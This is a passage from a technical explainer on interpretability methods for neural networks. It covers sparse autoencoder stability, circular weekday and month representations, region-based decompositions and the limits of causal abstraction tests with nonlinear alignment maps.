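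Their explanation is that small dictionaries contain "molecules", or blends of atoms. One direction in the 2,048-entry SAE was about 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a", while the largest SAE had a separate entry for each. But this analysis treats the largest SAE's entries as the atoms, so it can't show that those entries are indivisible.

The largest SAEs were also allowed 128 active entries, compared with 32 for the small ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the small SAEs 128 as well, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared. The feature's return in the largest SAEs may therefore have more to do with sparsity than with size, which fits the finding that SAEs with too few active concepts learn mixtures.

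### How far the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring overlap in opposite directions. Peng and colleagues counted how many entries of a small dictionary reappear in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues counted how many entries of a large dictionary have a counterpart in a smaller one. Both results can be right, since a large dictionary can keep most of the smaller one's entries and add many new ones.

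A larger dictionary could look less stable because a smaller percentage of its features recur, even though more of them recur in total. For example, Paulo and Belrose's 42% of 32,768 entries is about 13,800, and their 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, though these figures come from different models. The studies broadly agree that common concepts recur more often than rare ones.

The findings on sparsity conflict more seriously. Peng and colleagues blame feature splitting on too few active entries, but all three seed studies found that TopK SAEs with more active entries were less stable. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, 64% of entries were stable when 64 could be active, 56% when 128 could and only 3% when 256 could. The last setting is extreme, because 256 is half the layer's 512 dimensions, and 69% of the dictionary never fired. Even so, the trend is a reason not to choose the sparsity that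 gives the most repeatable dictionary, since that setting may allow too few active entries to separate the features.

The tests also don't yet cover the intermediate layers of ordinary language models, which most interpretability researchers study. Peng and colleagues examined only embedding models and suggest testing those layers next. Their work is the best argument so far that SAEs converge on part of a common set of features, but it doesn't overturn the evidence that a large part of any particular dictionary depends on the training run.

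### Stable blends

A method can be repeatable and still return the wrong units, as with the "goldfinch" direction. PCA gives the same components, apart from their signs, whenever it is run on the same data, because its calculation involves no random choices.

Crowded SAE entries may be a real example of repeatable mistakes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that such entries are close together because each blends in the same atom, in this case the shared location. Consistent with this, the median cosine between their Gemini entries for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 entries to 0.008 in the largest one. If Peng and colleagues are right, some of the crowded entries that Lim and colleagues found to be stable may be blends that every run makes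 in the same way.

Agreement between different networks is stronger evidence, but it has a similar weakness. At a correlation of 0.7, about 11,000 of the 131,072 entries in the largest Gemini SAE matched entries in the Nemotron SAE, including ones for mechanical bearings and for trade tariffs. The matched concepts are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one network. They could still reflect regularities in the text that both networks encode but neither uses in the form the SAE gives them.

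### Does a concept respond whenever it should?

Even an entry that reappears in every run may respond to only some of the inputs its label describes. People usually label an entry by looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see texts that fit the label but fail to activate the entry. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this by giving a language model 15 texts that activate an entry and asking it to write ten similar ones. The entry's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

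This test was run on an SAE with about a million entries for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate an entry as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

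So about 6% of the interpretable entries performed badly, but Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly four-fifths of the dictionary, mostly entries that were too rare or depended on a longer context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and this held after they controlled for frequency. This is evidence against the idea that larger SAEs are simply better. It is consistent with the results on hierarchies from Peng and colleagues, who measured only the best entry for each label, which can improve while the average gets worse.

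Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to replicate the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 entries per layer. They succeeded in the basic case. An entry labelled as mentions of coffee activated on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. But it did not activate on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema".

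Other entries responded too widely. One in a later layer, labeled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". One for Morocco responded to other words containing "mor", and one for exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to exposure in photography. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so we can't estimate from them how common such failures are. They also acknowledge that the automatic label may be at fault. The "coffin" entry could be a reliable detector of the letters "coff", in which case the SAE found a real component and the label misidentified it.

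### Repeating methods with few concepts

All of these experiments used SAEs, so there is little direct evidence on whether a nonlinear method with a few concepts, such as the bird explainer, gives the same result when repeated. We should expect the bird explainer's concepts to vary because they can rotate so freely without changing the output.

A test would need a different matching rule, since a nonlinear decoder doesn't assign each concept a fixed direction. Researchers could train the explainer with many seeds, record each concept's value on the same photographs and match concepts whose values are highly correlated, much as Peng and colleagues matched SAE entries by activity. They would also have to check whether each recurring concept merely copies the classifier's score, since such a concept would reappear in every run.

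## Directions, clusters or curved surfaces

Most of the tests so far look for a concept's direction. The days of the week show why a concept might have another shape. In several language models, the activation vectors for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Suppose, for simplicity, that the circle has a radius of 1 and the days lie at equal distances around it:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
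|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 51° | 103° | 154° | 206° | 257° | 309° |
| First axis | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second axis | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

We could describe these points as seven clusters. This would preserve which day a text mentions but lose the order of the days, including the fact that Tuesday is closer to Monday than Friday is. A network with only the cluster labels would need a lookup table to work out what day comes two days after Saturday. Covering shifts of one to seven days from each day would take 49 entries.

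The two axes together preserve all the information, including a point's distance from the centre, but neither axis means anything by itself. Tuesday and Sunday have the same score on the first axis, and we could rotate the two axes together by any angle without losing any information.

The angle keeps the weekdays in order and makes the arithmetic easy, since two days after Saturday is 257° + 103° = 360°, which is Monday again. It leaves out the distance from the centre, which might reflect something like how strongly the text is about a weekday.

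The angle is one-dimensional, because a single number fixes a point's place on the circle, but no single direction captures it. As a point moves around the circle, its score along any direction rises and falls, so the same score usually occurs at two different places. A direction at 10° gives the seven days different scores, but their order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which isn't calendar order. A nonlinear encoder like the bird explainer's could return something close to the angle as one concept, with a sudden jump where 360° becomes 0°. An SAE entry can't do this, because it depends only on the score along one direction.

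### Evidence for directions

Many concepts seem to need only one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from earlier research, including the positions of pieces in networks trained on the board game Othello, the truth of statements, and the latitude and longitude of places. The usual evidence is a probe, a weighted sum of the layer's numbers that predicts the concept's value.

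But a quantity that a probe predicts well may still occupy more than one direction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. A probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters since the last line break. Yet the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Similarly, we can work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height alone, although the staircase also turns.

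### How a sparse autoencoder covers a curve

An SAE can still rebuild a curve with many directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle, which is an example of a manifold (a smooth curve or surface of any dimension). The larger SAEs "tiled" the circle with entries that were each active on a shorter arc, which slowly reduced the loss.

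The sparsity penalty explains why, since it grows with the total strength of the entries used. With four entries pointing east, north, west and south, the point halfway between east and north needs two strengths of 0.71, a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced entries, the highest total for any point on the circle is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Finer tiling therefore keeps reducing the penalty, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

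Entries that tile a common curve aren't available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that get at least one entry grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the size of the dictionary. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary 16 times as large finds only 8 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one entry, yet an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

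Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real networks. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped improving the SAEs. Points on the real weekday circle also vary in distance from the centre, and Engels and colleagues compare the shape to a cone, so the problem may be mild in practice.

Real SAEs do break curves into pieces, though. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each curve was spread over many overlapping entries. Ideally, a small, fixed group of entries would span the space that contains the curve and would be active at every point on it. In the curve for years, some entries followed the last digit, activating once every ten years, and others followed the decade, so nobody would discover the curve by looking at just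 one of these entries.

The researchers then tried to regroup the entries. Grouping them by similar direction failed for colours, temperatures and days, but grouping them by how often they activate together worked better. The researchers suggest that tiling may also explain why SAEs change with the random seed, since two runs can divide the same curve at different places. This fits the earlier finding that the unstable entries of different runs span much the same space.

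### Do models use the weekday circle?

Engels and colleagues wanted a test for features that are truly multidimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. The weekday circle doesn't split into independent parts, because if a day's first coordinate is −0.90, its second can only be 0.43 or −0.43.

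The researchers looked for irreducible features in GPT-2 by grouping SAE entries with similar directions into 1,000 clusters and scoring each cluster on approximate versions of these criteria. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years formed circles and ranked in the top 30. Few other high-scoring clusters were interpretable, and the researchers don't know why.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In the early layers of both models, they moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.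 GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so a model can have this geometry without being able to calculate with it.

These experiments show that the seven positions matter, but not whether the arcs between them do. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved the activation vector from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. In the idealised circle above, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. The midpoint along the circle is at 77°, between Tuesday and Wednesday. As expected, steering along the curve moved the model's predictions smoothly through the days in between, while steering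 in a straight line made them jump.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this smoothness depends on the layer. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a change there goes through little further processing. When they steered the same model at layer 2, its behaviour stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28, and found seven areas of low sensitivity, one around each day, extending outwards like spokes.

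They then looked for anything that might occupy the arcs between days. Time of day was a good candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the vector towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while steering the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

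Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the arcs either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors mostly stayed near one of the two spokes and moved inwards as the odds became more even. In ordinary web text, vectors for the same day were widely scattered, mainly because each context shifted all seven days together. Removing that shift left seven distinct clusters.

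This is good evidence that early layers represent the days as seven states, though low sensitivity is an indirect sign of what a layer represents. Part of the pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict weekday names, and weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues suggest next testing colours, which vary continuously.

### Adding months without turning the circle

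Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not use the method of turning a circle halfway, which a model could use if it stores months on a circle.

As evidence, the researchers copied part of the model's activation vector from one prompt to another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it produced 14, or sometimes 114. In more than 60% of such tests, the model gave the expected number or that number plus 100. The month circle can't explain the 14, since 2 and 14 are the same point on a circle of twelve. The circle is present at the word "August". But at the end of the question, where the model combines the two numbers,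 the researchers couldn't reliably detect a circle for the answer until several layers after the addition.

The numbers lie on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The number 14 is four-tenths of the way around the circle of period 10 and four-fifths of the way around the circle of period 5. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%. The same neurons handle months, weekdays and hours.

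This is consistent with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed which day the model read from the question. Later layers can read the day or month from a circle even if the addition happens elsewhere. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. They also had to exaggerate the number circles tenfold to steer its answers, so other components probably contribute.

### Counting characters

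The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better example of geometry that a model computes with. To break lines correctly, the model must compare the number of characters so far in the line with the line's width. It represents both quantities along curves. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (components that compare and move information between positions in the text) that rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset. These heads respond strongly when the count is slightly below the line width. Several heads with different offsets together accurately estimate how much room is left.

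A count stored along a single direction couldn't be rotated, because linear operations in one dimension can only stretch or shift it. Fitting 150 values on one line would also require either very long vectors or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts.

The researchers made two causal checks. First, they removed the six-dimensional space that contains the curve, which greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Second, in one prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they replaced the model's count with the average vector for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

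At the end of the computation, a direction is again a good description. The model represents the room left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular spaces, so a single flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

### When size carries the information

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise and repeat it. The smallest networks used a code that depends on magnitude, with a different scale for each position in the sequence.

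Suppose A is the direction (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the network stores the first letter at full size and the second at a tenth of it. The four possible sequences are then

BB = (0, 1.1), BA = (0.1, 1), AB = (1, 0.1), AA = (1.1, 0)

These points lie on a straight line in the order given, and their second letter alternates between B and A, so no direction can separate sequences ending in A from those ending in B. The vector still contains the second letter, but reading it requires identifying the first letter and subtracting its contribution.

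To test this causally, the researchers trained an intervention that learned the scale for each position and used that scale to replace one stored item with another. The intervention worked in the smallest networks, while larger ones stored the items linearly. This refutes the claim that networks always use directions, but it is weak evidence about large language models, which have far more capacity.

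### Polytopes and clusters

Another approach divides activation space into regions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed an early version in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. For any fixed pattern of which neurons are on and off, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant. Each pattern that can occur corresponds to a flat-sided region, or polytope. The absolute-value network from earlier has two regions, one where it outputs x and one where it outputs −x.

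The description is exact but becomes unmanageable, since even 20 neurons have over a million possible patterns. Llama's neurons also use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so they have no sharp boundaries. The areas of low sensitivity around the seven days are a more practical kind of region, defined by whether the network's behaviour changes noticeably.

Clustering gives a much shorter list. The common K-means algorithm assigns each activation vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. But replacing a vector with its centre discards its position within the cluster. That helps explain why clustering reproduced an image classifier's predictions less well than PCA and matrix factorisation in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

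### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a richer model, the mixture of factor analysers, which describes both the region and the position within it:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of region k. The columns of Wₖ are a few directions that belong to that region, and z holds the vector's position along them. The model assumes that z and the noise follow bell curves, so each region is a blurred ellipsoid. Training adjusts each region's centre, directions and frequency, along with the amount of noise, to make the observed activation vectors as probable as possible.

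A vector can belong partly to several regions. Its share in region k is

πₖp(x|k) / (π₁p(x|1) + π₂p(x|2) + …)

where πₖ is the region's frequency and p(x|k) is how probable the vector is within it. Suppose one region has a frequency of 0.2 and gives the vector a probability density of 0.03, and another has a frequency of 0.6 and gives it 0.01. Both products are 0.006, so each region gets half.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each region had 10 directions, and each mixture learned from 100 million activation vectors. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres. Concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

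### Why only the subspace is determined

The directions in Wₖ can rotate without changing the model. Suppose a region has two directions, (2, 0) and (0, 1). Its vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and zero covariance. The directions (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71) give the same variances, since 1.41² + 1.41² ≈ 4 and 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1. The covariance is also still zero, since (1.41 × 0.71) − (1.41 × 0.71) = 0.

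The rotation problem of factor analysis recurs in every region. For any rotation Q, replacing W with WQ and z with Qᵀz changes neither Wz nor the bell curve of z, so the data determine the flat space that the directions span but not the individual directions.

Shafran and colleagues accept this and treat the space as the meaningful unit. But in one analysis they label individual directions as capturing meaning or grammar. In the film region, one direction promotes words about fantasy and another promotes words about television. These labels describe one possible set of axes, and a rotation could mix the labeled directions.

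### How well regions work

One test measures how well a method can isolate information in a model. In one task, researchers try to change the continent that the model associates with a city without affecting the city's other attributes. The other tasks concern a city's country and language, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table compares the mixture with SAEs and two supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to change, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace to change. Scores are percentages.

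| Task | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language, Gemma | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country, Gemma | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Continent, Llama | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language, Llama | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Country, Llama | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
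| Multiple choice, Llama | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat DBM, a strong baseline, on five of the eight tasks, and SAEs on all eight. But these mixtures were smaller than the ones described above, with only 25 to 250 regions, and Shafran and colleagues trained them on the tasks' own prompts. They also used DBM, with its labelled examples, to choose which parts of the mixture to change.

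The five wins are all on the tasks about cities, where a single factor analyser covering the whole space did just as well as the mixture, so these wins aren't evidence for regions. Regions made a large difference only on the multiple-choice task, where the single analyser scored about 35% on both models. However, DBM beat the mixture on that task.

The steering results are better evidence for the large mixtures. Shafran and colleagues moved the activation vector part of the way towards a region's centre, replacing x with (1 − s)x + sμₖ for some s between 0 and 1. The model then continued the words "I think that", and another language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. For SAEs, they added an entry's direction to the vector. On Gemma, the median score for region centres was roughly double that for SAE entries. On Llama it was about a third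 higher, though results were weaker in the earlier of the two layers. A supervised steering method and asking for the concept in the prompt both did better.

The centres seem to work better as points to move towards than as directions to add. In a smaller test on one Gemma layer, adding a centre to the vector instead of moving the vector towards it reduced the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. Both scores are low, out of a maximum of 2. Increasing the number of regions didn't consistently help.

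Shafran and colleagues also report that, by length, interpretable parts make up 96% of the mixture's decomposition of a vector and 29% of an SAE's. This comparison is less convincing. The mixture's decomposition has only two parts, a centre and an offset, while an SAE's has many. People judged the offsets by comparing similar and dissimilar texts, while a language model judged the SAE entries from existing descriptions.

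SAEs also do not always reconstruct more accurately than mixtures. In the paper's table of errors, the largest mixtures are more accurate at two of the four layers, although the paper's discussion describes SAEs as more accurate throughout. However, a mixture can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs because it has to assign every vector to a region, even when none fits.

### The geometry built into each method

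Every extraction method makes assumptions about the shape of a concept. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that even different types of SAE make their own assumptions. Each type can detect concepts that match its assumptions and may miss others. In their experiments, SAEs failed on concepts that flat boundaries can't separate and on sets of concepts with different numbers of dimensions. They designed a distance-based SAE to handle both, but concluded that no single design suits every concept.

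A standard SAE entry becomes active when its score passes a threshold, so its boundary is flat. Suppose the Monday entry points along (1, 0) and needs a score above 0.9. A Tuesday vector 1.5 times the normal length is (0.94, 1.17), so it activates the Monday entry too. A TopK SAE that keeps only the strongest entry would activate only the Tuesday entry, because the vector scores 1.5 on Tuesday's direction and 0.94 on Monday's. But using TopK means assuming that the same number of entries should be active on every input.

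Bhalla and colleagues saw these differences on the real weekday curve. They sampled points around it and coloured each by its most active entry. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on total strength divided it with flat cuts. The table summarises how the main methods would treat the idealised week.

| Method | Assumed shape of a concept | What becomes of the week |
|---|---|---|
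| SAE with a penalty on total strength | One side of a flat boundary | Overlapping slices |
| TopK SAE | A range of angles | Wedges |
| K-means | A compact cluster | Seven centres in no order |
| Mixture of factor analysers | A blurred, flattened ellipsoid | Seven clouds, or one filled disc |
| Curve through the averages | A continuous line in a known order | A ring |

If a mixture used a single region for the whole week, it would risk becoming a "filled disc", because its bell curve would be highest at the centre of the circle, where there are no days. A curve fitted through the days avoids this, but it makes every point on the arcs between them look meaningful. Researchers also need to know the order of the days before they can fit the curve, so this method is hard to use for concepts nobody has thought of.

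### When the descriptions predict differently

Two descriptions are interchangeable if we can convert each into the other and they predict the same behaviour. For points exactly on the circle, the angle and the two coordinates meet both conditions. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that ten dictionary entries, with two or three active at a time, closely reconstruct the curve for all 150 character counts, so we can describe the same computation as interactions between entries or as rotations of a curve. The curve is the simpler description, and the researchers call the extra work of following many separate entries a "complexity tax".

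Regions and directions can also be interchangeable. On Gemma's three tasks about cities, Shafran and colleagues got about the same scores using only the region centres as with the full mixture. The single factor analyser, which has one centre and relies on its directions, also matched the mixture. We therefore can't tell from high scores on those tasks which description is closer to what the model uses.

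Interventions can help show which description fits better. Suppose we turn Monday's vector 20° towards Tuesday, about 39% of the way. The model's behaviour should also move about 39% of the way if later layers use the angle, but hardly change if they use clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the result is closer to the cluster prediction at layer 2 and to the angle prediction at layer 28, so the better description depends on the layer.

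Moving the vector towards the centre is a different test because it keeps the angle the same, so a description that uses only the angle predicts no change. The vectors for uncertain prompts moved inwards in this way, which suggests that the distance from the centre carries information the angle leaves out, but doesn't show that later layers use it.

A method that extracts a few nonlinear concepts could reduce the weekday plane to an angle and reconstruct all seven days exactly, but still incorrectly predict what happens when someone rotates the vector by 20° at layer 2.

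## Changing the concepts inside the network

Turning a weekday vector by 20° tests one description of one curve. A more general test copies a single internal value from one input to another to compare the network with a whole proposed algorithm. This directly tests causal use, but it can give a perfect score to a network that has learned nothing.

### Swapping one value between two sentences

A good language model completes "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One proposed algorithm for this task has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. To test whether a network works this way, we need a second sentence in which the variable has the other value, such as "Friends Mary and John found a coin in the park. Mary gave it to". The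 test has five steps:

1. Run the network on the Mary sentence and record the activation vector at a chosen layer.
2. Run the network on the Juana sentence up to the same layer.
3. Rewrite both vectors with an alignment map, an invertible function that reserves some coordinates for the variable.
4. Replace those coordinates in the Juana vector with the ones from the Mary vector, leaving the rest alone.
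5. Convert the result back into an activation vector and let the later layers run.

If the network uses the variable, it should now treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". An answer of "John" would suggest that the swap carried over a name, and an answer of "Juana" would suggest that it had no effect.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. In the usual version, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, the alignment map is a rotation. For example, the map might give a vector (h₁, h₂) the coordinates 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and 0.6h₂ − 0.8h₁, with the first coordinate standing for the variable. The Juana vector (5, 0) then becomes (3, −4), and the Mary vector (0, 5) becomes (4, 3). Replacing Juana's first coordinate with Mary's gives (4, −4), which rotates back to (5.6, 0.8). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points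 out that swapping a single neuron is the special case in which the map leaves the vector unchanged.

Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after a swap, measured on test pairs held back from training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), one of the supervised methods compared with mixtures earlier, looks for a rotation that makes this accuracy high. Researchers choose the layer and the number of coordinates to reserve, keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable after each swap. If the match is close enough, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way.

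### Any network can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
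- Different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for at least one activation vector.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds almost surely for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when their weights are random and we ignore rounding. The third can fail in a model with a large vocabulary, but apparently rarely does.

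The proof constructs a map that acts as a lookup table containing the algorithm's answer to every swap. Suppose the Juana sentence produces the activation vector p and the Mary sentence produces q. The map can label p as (1, 1) and q as (2, 2). Either coordinate then identifies the sentence, so the first one contains the variable's value along with everything else about the input. Replacing Juana's first coordinate with Mary's turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), a label that no sentence produces. The map must convert this label into some activation vector, but nothing determines which one, so we can choose a vector for which the later layers output "Kristi". An unused vector is always available because the swaps can be numbered one by one, while the vectors that lead to a given answer are too numerous for that.

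Sutter and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to show whether the problem arises in practice.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

In the first experiment, a small network with three layers of 16 neurons received four short lists of numbers. It had to answer "yes" if the first two lists matched and the last two also matched, or if neither pair matched. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the results of the two checks are no longer available there as separate values. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so that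 conclusion depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

In a related experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute the same logical formula in one of two ways, either as "A and B, or B and C" or as "B, and either A or C", so they knew which algorithm each network used. With linear maps, that algorithm scored about 100% at the layer where the researchers had built it in, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms got nearly perfect scores, so the scores no longer showed which one the network had learned.

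The researchers then tried the task with Juana and Kristi on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised versions of all four. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every training step they tested, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

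Nonlinear maps didn't always succeed. They scored only about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers to an internal variable. They scored no more than 55% even on their 1.28 million training examples, but over 99% when there were 1,000. They probably lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set.

### Restraining the map

We can't avoid the problem by always using linear maps, because some features may be curved. A linear map can swap the whole plane that contains the weekday circle, but it can't swap the angle while keeping the distance from the centre. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model, but researchers who allow only linear maps are unlikely to find one. Researchers risk missing real features with linear maps and finding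 features that aren't there with unrestricted maps, which is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title.

They lean towards linear maps for the name task because those maps did well only once the model could solve it. But they admit that they can't formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these maps may partly learn the task.

Another option is to penalize complex maps. Suppose there are 1,000 swaps with two equally likely answers, so a plain list of the answers takes 1,000 bits. If a simple map takes 200 bits to describe and gets 90% of the answers right, correcting its mistakes takes about 470 more, for a total of 670. A complex map that gets every answer right but takes 10,000 bits is worse than the plain list. But the totals depend on how we choose to describe the maps, and a map for a truly curved feature would also take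 more bits to describe. Researchers who train probes have debated similar proposals for years, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled the matter.

Testing on held-out inputs seems more promising. In the main name experiments, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, nonlinear maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model but were still perfect on the trained one. Linear maps also did reasonably well on the trained model. This is good evidence that the maps for the random model had memorised names, though it comes from one task and one layer.

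Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, the trained network's score isn't evidence of anything it has learned. This check would have exposed the problem in the original name experiment, but it identifies bad maps and doesn't help researchers find a good one.

These controls matter because nonlinear methods are already scoring highest in comparisons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the coordinates through tanh, a function that squeezes numbers to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small neural network. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy as a percentage, averaged over layers.

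| Variable and model | DAS | With tanh | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carried one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 53 | – |
| Position of the right answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | – | 81 |
| Position of the right answer, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78 | 78 | 81 |

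The gains on cities are large but weak evidence for curved features. The small network added almost nothing to tanh there, and the team used it only during training, so the extensions may simply have helped the search find a better map. Arad and colleagues cite the results on random networks and ask for more controls to make sure the variables are really in the model.

### An illusion with a single direction

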